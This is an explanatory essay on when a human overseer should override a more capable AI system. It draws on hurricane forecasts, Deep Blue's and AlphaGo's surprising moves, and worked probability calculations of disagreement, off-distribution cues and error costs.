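# Telling superhuman insight from error: when should a person override a more capable AI?

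## Why is it hard to overrule a machine that is better than you?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) lets a person stop or replace what a system proposes. This is easy to justify while the person knows more than the system. It gets harder once the system performs better than the person, because when an output looks wrong, the person may have missed something or the system may be handling the case badly.

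In October 2026, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) had to publish a single track forecast for the storm that became Hurricane Isaias, but their models disagreed. Conventional weather models, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics, at first sent the storm toward southeastern Louisiana. A Google DeepMind model, which had learned from records of past weather, predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle. The forecasters kept close to the DeepMind model from the first advisory, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2 hurricane. They had chosen the right track, but they had no way to confirm that when they issued the forecast. The DeepMind model predicted the storm's strength less accurately than the NHC's own blend of models, according to KJZZ's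 *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). In the same report, Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, admitted to some discomfort because he does not know why the model gets the right answer.

### Terms

An *overseer* is the person with the authority to accept or reject what an AI system proposes or does. To *override* the system is to replace its output with the overseer's own choice or a safe default.

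A *superhuman system* outperforms the best people on average at a stated task, but not necessarily at related ones. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for 2025 with the models available to its staff. The DeepMind model was slightly more accurate than the official forecast at predicting the tracks of Atlantic storms 12 to 72 hours ahead, but the official forecasts beat the models at predicting sudden jumps in a storm's strength. The DeepMind model was therefore superhuman at one narrow task, by a small margin, compared with forecasters who could consult AI models themselves.

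A *surprising output* is one that a competent overseer would have judged unlikely or wrong before seeing it. An *insight* is a surprising output that is correct for reasons the overseer did not have. A situation is *off distribution* when it is unlike those developers trained and tested the system on, so the system's track record may not apply.

### Four outcomes

An overseer can accept or override a surprising output, and can be wrong either way. Automation researchers call accepting an error overreliance, or misuse, and overriding a correct output underreliance, or disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pairing of misuse and disuse to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley.

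In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four in an experiment. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave each person advice from a language model. They chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The breakdown of decisions below covers all advice, surprising or not.

| Share of all decisions | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
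|---|---|---|
| Person accepted it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Person overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

About two in three overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants were more likely to reject wrong advice (39%) than right advice (28%), but that is a small difference to act on. They were correct in about 64% of cases, and would have been correct in 75% if they had accepted all the advice. The researchers excluded professional dealers, so the figures illustrate the problem among ordinary buyers but don't measure how experts would do.

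### Why two simple rules fail

On those numbers, the obvious policy is always to defer, and for routine, low-stakes decisions that may well be the best policy available. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) grants that following a more accurate system everywhere can raise performance, but classes this as mere compliance because the user no longer distinguishes good advice from bad. The practical problem with always deferring is that errors are not evenly spread and can cluster in the cases where they do the most harm.

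In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared learned weather models with the leading physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They picked out the moments in 2018 and 2020 when heat, cold or wind exceeded anything in the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. Most of the learned models were more accurate than the physics model across all the data, but the physics model was more accurate on the record-breaking events at almost every forecasting range. The learned models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if something limited how far their forecasts could exceed it. A forecaster who always deferred to the learned models would have had better forecasts on ordinary days but worse ones during record-breaking events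 such as heatwaves.

Researchers disagree about whether newer systems share this weakness. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied learned models that produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. These models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble even on record-breaking heat, and the researchers attribute many of the earlier failures to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts. Their result covers heat, and it weakens the case that learned models must fail beyond their records. But a good average can still hide a small class of cases in which the better model does worse.

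People also tend to defer to AI where deference serves them worst. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions on which an AI model had justifiably low confidence, since it got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people on the 46 questions it got right but did not meaningfully help on the other 76.

The opposite rule, to override whatever looks wrong, fails because the overseer's sense of wrongness loses value as the system's lead grows. A small calculation makes this exact. Take a question with two possible answers, an overseer who is right with probability *p*, a system that is right with probability *a*, and errors that are independent of each other. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

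*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*].

Suppose the overseer is right 80% of the time. If the system is also right 80% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the system is right 90% of the time, it is right in 69% of disagreements, and at 99% it is right in 96% of them. The overseer's accuracy is the same in each case, but a better system makes fewer errors, so more of the disagreements come from the overseer's mistakes. If both tend to fail on the same hard cases, the overseer is even less likely to be right when they disagree.

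All of this assumes that the system's usual accuracy holds in the current case. If its accuracy falls to 50% in an unfamiliar situation while the overseer's stays at 80%, the system is right in only 20% of their disagreements. The overseer's feeling that something is off should then decide the matter, though it should count for almost nothing when the system is performing as usual.

### What an average leaves out

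The overseer usually knows only how well the machine does on average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that one learned model, FGN, gave better location forecasts than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. The physics ensemble was better on the other four or so. FGN also tended to underestimate peak winds. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, similarly judged the DeepMind model the best over the 2025 season but uneven from storm to storm.

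A machine's track record covers many kinds of cases, and its accuracy on a particular kind, such as storms that intensify fast or patients with a rare condition, may be far from its average. Rare cases barely affect the overall score. Chalumeau and colleagues note that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a weather model could predict every cyclone badly with little effect on its global score.

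### Two kinds of novelty

An overseer may be looking at an unfamiliar answer to a familiar situation. The Isaias forecast was roughly of this kind, since hurricanes do reach the northern Gulf coast but the predicted track was odd. In such cases the system's record still applies, and a strange answer may be the result of its superior skill.

The situation itself may also be unfamiliar, in which case even an ordinary-looking answer is open to doubt. When Zhang and colleagues examined forecasts of record heat, they found that the predictions were too close to normal temperatures. Such a forecast need not surprise anyone, so an overseer who looks closer only when surprised will miss this kind of error.

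Insight and error can occur together, as they did in forecasts of the April 2024 rainfall in Dubai. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak around the city at 60 mm in twelve hours. The highest value for that area in the models' training records was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm. A forecaster who rejected any forecast that seemed absurd for a desert city would have discarded the two good ones and kept the bad one.

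The researchers' explanation is that storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and the models had probably learned from those. An earlier experiment by some of the same team supports this. A model trained without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above could not forecast Category 5 storms, but when the team removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept its skill there. An overseer's own unfamiliarity with a situation is therefore a poor guide to whether it is off distribution for the system. The situation can be new to a place and to the local expert while the system has plenty of relevant examples from elsewhere.

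### Where the answer and the confidence figure come from

An AI system may give no sign that a case is unlike those it was trained on. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how learned weather models take relationships between variables such as pressure, wind and temperature from decades of past data, then apply them to current conditions. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the system to bring its outputs closer to known results. Once training ends, the system runs the same arithmetic on any input. It returns an answer for a storm unlike any on record just as it does for an ordinary one, and no step compares the new case with the old ones unless developers have built that step in.

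A system's confidence figure comes from the same arithmetic as its answer. A system that chooses among options scores each one and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A forecasting system may instead generate many forecasts and use the share that agree as its confidence. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a cyclone model that can generate up to 1,000. If the same gap in training affects every forecast, they can all agree and all be wrong.

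Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this overconfidence is built into a very common type of network. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Far enough out in a given direction, inputs stay inside a single region, where the gap between two options' scores generally widens with distance. With two options, a gap of 2 converts to 88% confidence. Roughly ten times further out, the gap is about 20, which converts to more than 99.99% confidence, even though the network was never trained on any examples near that input.

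A well-behaved classifier would instead spread its confidence almost evenly over the options when an input is far from its training data. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) sets out this standard and a design that meets it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) presents another remedy, which adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from the data. An overseer cannot assume that a given system includes either. The proof that a classifier can be highly confident about completely unfamiliar inputs concerns inputs at extreme distances from the data. Most real inputs lie closer, so the proof does not establish how often this happens.

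### Judging and checking

A person can judge an output by forming an opinion, from their own knowledge, about whether it is good, or check it with a test whose result does not depend on that opinion. Such a test is called a *verifier*, and examples include proof checkers, software tests and experiments. Checking an output this way does not require knowing how it was produced, just as anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how the key was cut.

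For the reasons above, human judgement becomes less reliable as a system's lead over people grows, but a sound test works as well on a superhuman output as on a mediocre one. Often no test exists, or its result comes too late to act on, as when a hurricane's landfall shows whether the forecast was right. In science, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* how to tell a real conceptual leap by an AI system from a hallucination, and observe that evaluation still relies on expert opinion, which is slow and subjective. Looking for contradictions among a system's outputs offers a partial check, since these may be visible even when nobody can judge which output is correct.

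An overseer who has to decide can look to six kinds of cue:

- Confidence, meaning the system's own figure for how likely it is to be right.
- Consistency, from one run to the next or across related questions. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, gave steadiness between runs as one reason for relying on AI models for Isaias, KSL reports. His colleague Dan Brown warns in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs.
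- Agreement of other systems. Learned and physics-based models make different types of error, Hogsett points out, which makes agreement between them informative. Learned models tend to fail on the same events, as Zhang and colleagues found, so agreement among them is worth less. It persuades people all the same: in the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice misled people who had started with the right answer 1.7% of the time overall, and more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one.
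- Explanation, whether the system supplies it or researchers extract it. In the used-car experiment explanations made people accept more advice, with no measurable improvement in telling right advice from wrong.
- An external test, where a verifier exists and there is time to run it.
- Private information, a relevant fact that the overseer has and the system lacks, such as the knowledge that an instrument feeding it data broke that morning.

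## How well did experts judge surprising moves in chess and Go?

Two public matches let experts judge a machine's odd moves as it made them. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. Chess and Go suit the question because every game ends in a clear result, and stronger programs can check a disputed move years later. Nobody in either match could override the machine, but Kasparov, Lee and the commentators had to decide, as an overseer would, whether a strange move was deep or simply bad.

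### Deep Blue's 44th move in game 1

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. It searched possible sequences of moves, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move with the best score. Kasparov won the first of the six games. Near the end, he had two pawns close to the far side of the board, where a pawn can become a queen. On its 44th move, Deep Blue moved a rook to Kasparov's end of the board, which did not stop the pawns. The game ended after Kasparov advanced a pawn once more, according to the game record in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

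Experts made little of Deep Blue's move 44 at the time. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, criticised several features of Deep Blue's play in that game but did not single out the move. Grandmaster John Nunn's notes from the same year do not criticise it either.

The move became famous 15 years later, when the statistician Nate Silver published *The Signal and the Noise*. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, had told Silver that a bug produced the move. Campbell gave the same account to Stephanie Foo in the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said that Deep Blue was already losing and was calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one, a random move produced by the bug.

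Nate Silver, as quoted by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, argued that Kasparov took the odd move for "a sign of superior intelligence". On this reading, Kasparov concluded that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that every natural move lost, and he played the rest of the match fearing an ability the computer did not have.

Campbell's explanation of the move is credible, since he helped build the machine. His claim about its effect on Kasparov is much weaker. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move, but he called the rest his theory and said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking with Kasparov's permission, told Foo that Kasparov found the idea ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. Kasparov has an interest in denying it, but reports from 1997 support the denial. Schaeffer and Plaat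 describe him as exuberant after game 1 and write that Deep Blue's play "exactly matched his expectations". A week after the match, Kasparov named game 2 as the decisive one.

There is some evidence that Kasparov's team looked at the move. Nunn's notes refer readers to a piece by "Frederic", presumably team member Frederic Friedel, on the alternative, a rook check. Friedel (2014) reported Nate Silver's claim in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* but neither confirmed nor denied it. He printed the position and invited readers to judge for themselves.

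### The admired moves of game 2

Press reports in 2012 made the story more dramatic by mixing details from two games. Klint Finley placed the buggy move at the end of the first game or the start of the second, "depending on who's telling the story". He quoted grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising an "incredibly refined move" that defended while Deep Blue was ahead. Seirawan can't have meant move 44 of game 1, because Deep Blue was losing at that point. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, links the remark to move 36 of game 2.

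At that point Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen, as most chess programs of the day would have done. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns, then placed a bishop on the square where Kasparov hoped to start a counterattack. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suggested people had been choosing Deep Blue's moves.

Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue at first favoured the queen raid, but its score for that move fell as the search went deeper. The program then spent about 15 minutes on the decision, instead of the usual three, and found the bishop move. Campbell said in a 2005 interview (Spicer 2006, *Oral History of Murray Campbell*) that newer computers could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had made in the game. Ten years later, Albert Silver found that three leading programs all chose Deep Blue's 36th move. They also rated the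 queen raid as good, provided the same bishop move followed. Experts were right to admire the play, but they overestimated how far it was beyond an ordinary program.

Nine moves later Deep Blue made a serious mistake. Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) reproduces the computer's log, which shows that it scored this move, its 45th, as leaving it ahead by the equivalent of 1.6 pawns. Kasparov could have forced a draw by checking the white king repeatedly with his queen, but he resigned. Chess players on the internet soon found the draw, and his team told him over lunch the next day. Komodo, a program from 2014, detects the problem within seconds.

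Greengard told Foo that Kasparov gave the computer the benefit of the doubt. Against a person, he might have tried the checks in case his opponent had miscalculated, but he assumed that a machine that had just played so well would not have allowed them. This is better evidence of overreliance than the story about the bug, because the resignation and the missed draw are on record and the account of Kasparov's motive comes from his own side. But Kasparov might have missed the draw against anyone, because the analysis runs slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search.

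### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In AlphaGo, one neural network proposed moves, another (the value network) estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search used both to explore sequences of play. DeepMind first trained the program to imitate human players, using about 30 million moves from online games, then had it improve by playing against itself.

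AlphaGo won the first game of the five-game match. On move 37 of the second, it played a shoulder hit, placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players conventionally avoided shoulder hits this high because they let the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. Professionals at first thought the move looked like a mistake, and Lee took unusually long to answer it. By the end of the day, they had changed their minds. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the top rank) commentating in English, called the move creative and unique. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote that evening in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that several creative moves had surprised the commentators.

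DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37. The estimate came from the part of the program trained to imitate human players, but people often misquote it as the odds against the move being good. About 325 points on the board were empty at the time, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked AlphaGo's move about 30 times more often than the program estimated a skilled human would.

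The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore measures how surprising the move was. AlphaGo evaluated the move's quality separately, using its search and value network, which together rated it above the moves a human would have made. An overseer who read the figure as a warning of probable error would have confused how surprising the move was with how good it was.

The evidence that move 37 was good is mainly that professionals praised it and AlphaGo won. Neither shows that it was better than the move a professional would have chosen. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, praised the move but also thought Lee's reply exquisite. The win is weak evidence for a move played so early, because the game went on for another 174 moves and An judged that the lead changed hands several times during them.

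Commentators also misjudged move 167 in the same game. They thought it was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back. But AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin. It would take a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. To a player who counts points, giving some away looks careless, although it may be the safest way to finish a won game. Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured it from about the middle of the game, while the professionals still could not tell who was ahead.

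### Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's reply

AlphaGo also won game 3, which settled the match. In game 4, on 13 March, it had a strong position by the middle of the game, and some commentators thought Lee could not win. Lee then wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. Gu Li, another 9-dan professional, called the move, the 78th of the game, divine. AlphaGo answered badly and eventually lost.

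Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but thought it was doing well until move 87. In a later message, reprinted by NPR (2016), he explained that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo made four moves, starting with the mistake, before that output dropped.

After its estimate had fallen, AlphaGo began to play strangely. Observers described moves 87 to 101 as very bad and typical of programs that use its search method. These programs look for the highest chance of winning. When every sensible move seems to lose, a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it can score as well as any other move. Someone watching for bizarre moves or a low estimate would have had a clear warning at move 87, but neither sign would have helped at move 79, when AlphaGo still had a good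 position to save.

Michael Redmond also revised his view of Lee's move. On the day of the game, he called move 78 "really brilliant" and credited it with the win, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that a day later, after going through the position carefully, Redmond was convinced that the move "didn't actually work", meaning that a correct answer would have defeated it.

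If Redmond was right, AlphaGo was still winning when Lee played the move, and its estimate of about 70% may have been reasonable until it replied. In that case, AlphaGo made a mistake in its reply and then took eight moves to reflect that mistake in its estimate. The commentators were also wrong to infer that Lee's move was sound because it succeeded.

DeepMind had no ready explanation. Garlock found senior members of the team going over the game with Redmond after the match and again at breakfast the next morning. According to NPR, the programmers also admitted that they did not play Go well enough to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves. An overseer without that skill can read every number inside the system and still not be able to tell which of its moves are bad.

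David Ormerod, who analysed the match for a Go website, suspected that AlphaGo's search was at fault. A program cannot explore every sequence, so it concentrates on those that seem relevant and may discard one that matters. DeepMind later put the chance of Lee's move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37, which fits this explanation. A search guided by such a low probability would spend little effort preparing a reply in advance. That can explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why its estimate of its chance of winning stayed high after Lee played it.

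David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, later called failures of this kind "delusions", in which the program misjudges a position and keeps misjudging it as play continues. On this account, the fault lies in what the program had learned, so a longer search using the same faulty judgement may not correct it. Researchers have since deliberately provoked such failures in Go programs.

AlphaGo gave two moves the same very low probability of being played by a human. Professionals came to regard one as a fine idea, but Redmond concluded that the other was unsound.

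### The early move in game 5

AlphaGo won the last game after what looked like another error. Starting with move 48, it played a sequence in the lower right. According to published commentary, this used up threats it could have saved for later and let Lee take the lead. Redmond suspected that it had overlooked a standard trick called the tombstone squeeze. Human players memorize the pattern, but a program that hasn't learned it must calculate a long series of moves to find it.

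On the day of the game, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early on. In his post on the result that same day, he wrote that the early move had looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move". The same post quotes Redmond, who thought move 48 resembled the error in game 4.

The first verdict, that AlphaGo had made a mistake, is better supported. Critics could name the sequence it had missed and what it lost as a result, while those who suggested the play was creative offered no line of play to support that view. AlphaGo recovered, drawing level by about move 90 and winning after 280 moves, but a stronger player can make a mistake and still win. Move 37 had embarrassed the sceptics, which made it tempting to give the machine the benefit of the doubt, as Kasparov had done when he resigned.

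### Which moves became famous

The table sorts these moves by what would have happened if an overseer had acted on the experts' first recorded judgement.

| Outcome | Move | How long the verdict took |
|---|---|---|
| Good move accepted | Deep Blue's bishop move, game 2 | Admired at once; later programs reproduced it by 2005 |
| Good move overridden | AlphaGo's move 37, game 2 | Professionals changed their minds within the day |
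| Error accepted | Deep Blue's move 45, game 2 | About a day |
| Error accepted, if Nate Silver is right about Kasparov | Deep Blue's move 44, game 1 | 15 years |
| Error overridden | AlphaGo's move 79, game 4 | Same day |
| Error overridden, probably | AlphaGo's move 48, game 5 | DeepMind gave two answers |

The entry for move 79 gives the experts more credit than the evidence supports. The reports that call the move a mistake were written after the game, when everyone knew that AlphaGo's position had collapsed. They don't show that a professional who could have stopped the move would have done so in the few minutes available.

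All four outcomes occurred, but six moves are too few to show how often each one does, and these six are not a representative sample. People remember moves that startled the audience and then seemed to decide the game. They soon forget a strange move that proves slightly worse than the usual one, and they may never notice an error that looks ordinary. Retelling distorts the sample further, as happened when people confused Deep Blue's two games.

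The evidence is more mixed for a less famous set of moves, those by Deep Blue that Nunn criticised. Albert Silver compared Nunn's criticisms with analysis by the chess engine Komodo, and his reviews of games 1, 3 and 4 cover eight of the criticised moves. Komodo's analysis supported Nunn on three of them. On two more, it favoured a different move but indicated that Deep Blue's did little harm. The remaining three were Komodo's own choices, including one that Nunn called "very ugly" (*Komodo 8*, part 2). Two of those three belonged to a single plan, so they are not independent cases. Silver also chose which positions to discuss, and Komodo can be wrong. Even so, a top grandmaster with time to reflect was clearly right about fewer than half of these moves.

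Nunn also had difficulty judging what Deep Blue had calculated. In 1998, using the best software he had, he believed that Kasparov had missed a win late in game 4. The chess engine Komodo later found a defence, and Deep Blue's log from the day of the game contained the same one.

Deep Blue's developers saw far more of its strange moves than any audience did. During its preparation, grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against it almost daily and reported moves that looked stupid. The team traced the cause, which was sometimes a flaw in the program and sometimes Benjamin's misjudgement. Campbell recalled cases where they assumed a bug and found, after a long investigation, that any other move would have lost or made the position much worse. He told Spicer that by the later stages a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug". He was speaking from memory and gave no count. He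 also limited the claim to programs that the team had debugged, and the bug he blamed for move 44 had survived the debugging.

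## How likely is a surprising output to be right?

Campbell could give only an impression of how often Deep Blue's strange moves were good. An overseer who wants a number needs to estimate how accurate the system and the overseer each are, how often cases arise that the system is not prepared for, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Disagreement on a yes-or-no question

Write *a* for the system's accuracy and *h* for the overseer's. If their errors are independent, the earlier formula puts the chance that the system is right in a disagreement at

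*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that on distribution the system is right in 99% of cases and the overseer in 80%, as in the earlier example. They disagree in about 21% of cases, and the system is right in 96% of those disagreements. Off distribution, suppose the system does no better than a coin toss, while the overseer, who also finds the cases unfamiliar, drops to 70%. The system is then right in only 30% of disagreements.

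The overseer usually doesn't know which situation applies. If 2% of cases are off distribution, 100,000 cases break down like this:

| | On distribution | Off distribution | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Disagreements | 20,188 | 1,000 | 21,188 |
| System right | 19,404 | 300 | 19,704 |
| Overseer right | 784 | 700 | 1,484 |
| System's share of disagreements | 96% | 30% | 93% |

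The system is still right in 93% of all disagreements. But the few off-distribution cases account for almost half of the disagreements in which the overseer is right.

Disagreement is weak evidence that something is wrong. It occurs in 50% of off-distribution cases and 20.6% of the others, so it is about 2.4 times as common off distribution. This *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the cue. The overseer multiplies the starting odds of being off distribution, 2 to 98, by 2.4 to get roughly 5 to 100. A disagreement therefore raises the chance of being off distribution from 2% to a little under 5%.

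### How the costs set the threshold

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses hiring to show how the probability needed to justify a decision depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. A firm should hire an applicant if the chance that the applicant is good is at least *B*/(*B* + *G*), where *B* is the loss from hiring a bad worker and *G* is the loss from turning away a good one. For an overseer, *B* becomes the loss from accepting an error and *G* the loss from rejecting an insight. If the two losses are equal, the overseer should accept any output that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting an error is ten times as bad as rejecting an insight, the output needs at least about a 91% chance of being right.

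In the illustration, if wrongly overriding the AI is as bad as wrongly deferring to it, overriding is worthwhile only when the chance of being off distribution exceeds about 49%. That chance is estimated before the overseer takes the disagreement itself into account. Raising it from 2% to 49% requires a cue with a likelihood ratio of about 47, such as an alarm that sounds in 94% of off-distribution cases and only 2% of others.

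If accepting an error is ten times as bad as rejecting an insight, the threshold falls to about 3.4%. A likelihood ratio of about 1.7 is then enough to reach it. An alarm would provide that ratio if it sounded in 35% of off-distribution cases and 20% of the others.

| Cost of accepting an error, compared with rejecting an insight | Chance of being off distribution above which overriding pays | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 2% |
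|---|---|---|
| Half | 89% | 380 |
| Equal | 49% | 47 |
| Twice | 25% | 16 |
| Five times | 9% | 4.8 |
| Ten times | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| Twenty times | 0.6% | Below 1: override unless a cue is reassuring |

If wrongly accepting an output is more than about 13 times as bad as wrongly overriding one, the overseer should override the AI whenever they disagree, without waiting for a cue. Stakes can therefore matter more than cues. An overseer with only weak cues may still have enough to decide if they know that one mistake would be far worse than the other.

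Whether it is worse to reject an insight or accept an error can also vary from case to case. Suppose that failing to warn a city about a hurricane does ten times as much harm as a needless evacuation. If a model unexpectedly predicts landfall there, rejecting an insight is the worse mistake. With the accuracies above, overriding the model would not be worthwhile even if the forecasters were certain that the storm was off distribution. But a slight doubt justifies a warning if the model unexpectedly predicts that the storm will miss the city, because accepting an error is then the worse mistake.

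The value of a good alarm also depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. An overseer who always accepts the system's answer is wrong in 1,484 of the disagreements in the table. With a perfect alarm for off-distribution cases, an overseer who rejected every flagged answer would be wrong in 1,084, accepting 784 wrong answers on distribution and rejecting 300 right ones off it. That would reduce losses by 27% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and by 45% if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one.

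### Errors in common

People and machines often find the same cases hard, so their errors may not be independent. Suppose the system is right with probability *a*, the overseer is right with probability *h*, and both are wrong with probability *w*. Then only the system is right with probability 1 − *h* − *w*, and only the overseer is right with probability 1 − *a* − *w*. If *w* rises while *a* and *h* stay fixed, both probabilities fall by the same amount, which is a larger share of the smaller one. Shared errors therefore make the more accurate party more likely to be right in a disagreement.

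On distribution, if errors were independent, both parties would be wrong in 0.2% of cases and the system would be right in 96% of disagreements. If both were wrong in 0.6% of cases, the system would be right in 98% of disagreements. If they were never wrong together, it would still be right in 95%, so no pattern of errors much helps an overseer who is right 80% of the time against a system that is right 99% of the time. Off distribution, shared errors favor the overseer. If both were wrong in 25% of cases instead of 15%, the system would be right in 17% of disagreements instead of 30%.

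If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, these changes leave the threshold at 49%, because *w* cancels out when the overseer compares the two probabilities. If one is ten times as harmful as the other, the changes raise the threshold from 3.4% to about 5.9%. Shared errors also reduce the number of disagreements, so more mistakes go unnoticed.

Even when we know how confident each party is, we still need to know how their errors overlap. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider parties whose confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that events a party gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

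A constructed set of 130 questions shows how this can happen:

| Questions | Overseer's chance of "yes" | System's chance of "yes" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 20 | 80% | 33% | No |
| 20 | 33% | 80% | No |
| 10 | 33% | 33% | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated in this example. Each gives "yes" an 80% chance on 100 questions, and "yes" is correct for 80 of them. Each gives "yes" a 33% chance on the other 30, and "yes" is correct for ten of them. Each party is therefore right on 100 of the 130 questions, or 77%. Following whoever is more confident gets only 80 right, or 62%, because the more confident party is wrong every time they disagree. Answering "no" whenever they disagree would get 120 right, but under the theorem that rule must also fail on some other set of questions.

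Peng and colleagues identify one way to collaborate that avoids the problem, in which one party corrects only the other's "obvious" errors. The disagreement formula shows why this is safer. An overseer who is right 80% of the time overall may be right 99.9% of the time on some kinds of question, such as whether a patient is already dead. On those questions, a system with 99% accuracy is right in only 9% of disagreements. The formula should therefore use each party's accuracy on the kind of question at hand.

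### More than two possible answers

On a yes-or-no question, if the system is wrong, an overseer who disagrees with it must be right. With more than two possible answers, they can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that on an unfamiliar problem the system is right 30% of the time and the overseer 20%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They then disagree in 94% of cases. In those cases, the system is right about 25% of the time, the overseer about 15%, and neither about 60%.

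This overseer has good reason to think the system is wrong, but would make matters worse by substituting their own answer. A professional who rejected AlphaGo's move 37 would likewise have had to choose a replacement from more than 300 other points. If mistakes by either would be equally harmful, a person should substitute their own answer only in the kinds of case where they are more accurate than the system. If neither is reliable, a safe default may be better than either answer.

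When the answer is a number, the overseer can limit it instead of replacing it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes a petrol station manager whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. Because the station around the corner charges $4.80, the manager refuses to go above $5.00. A cap like this can't make the price worse as long as it is never below the best price, but a lower cap will sometimes pull a good recommendation down.

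Chen and colleagues show that such limits usually add nothing when the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data. In their simplest example, the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging *n* observations, so its average squared error is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. The cap cannot help once the average squared error it introduces by being too low is at least σ²/*n*. Having 100 times as much data makes the algorithm's average squared error 100 times smaller but does not improve the manager's rule of thumb.

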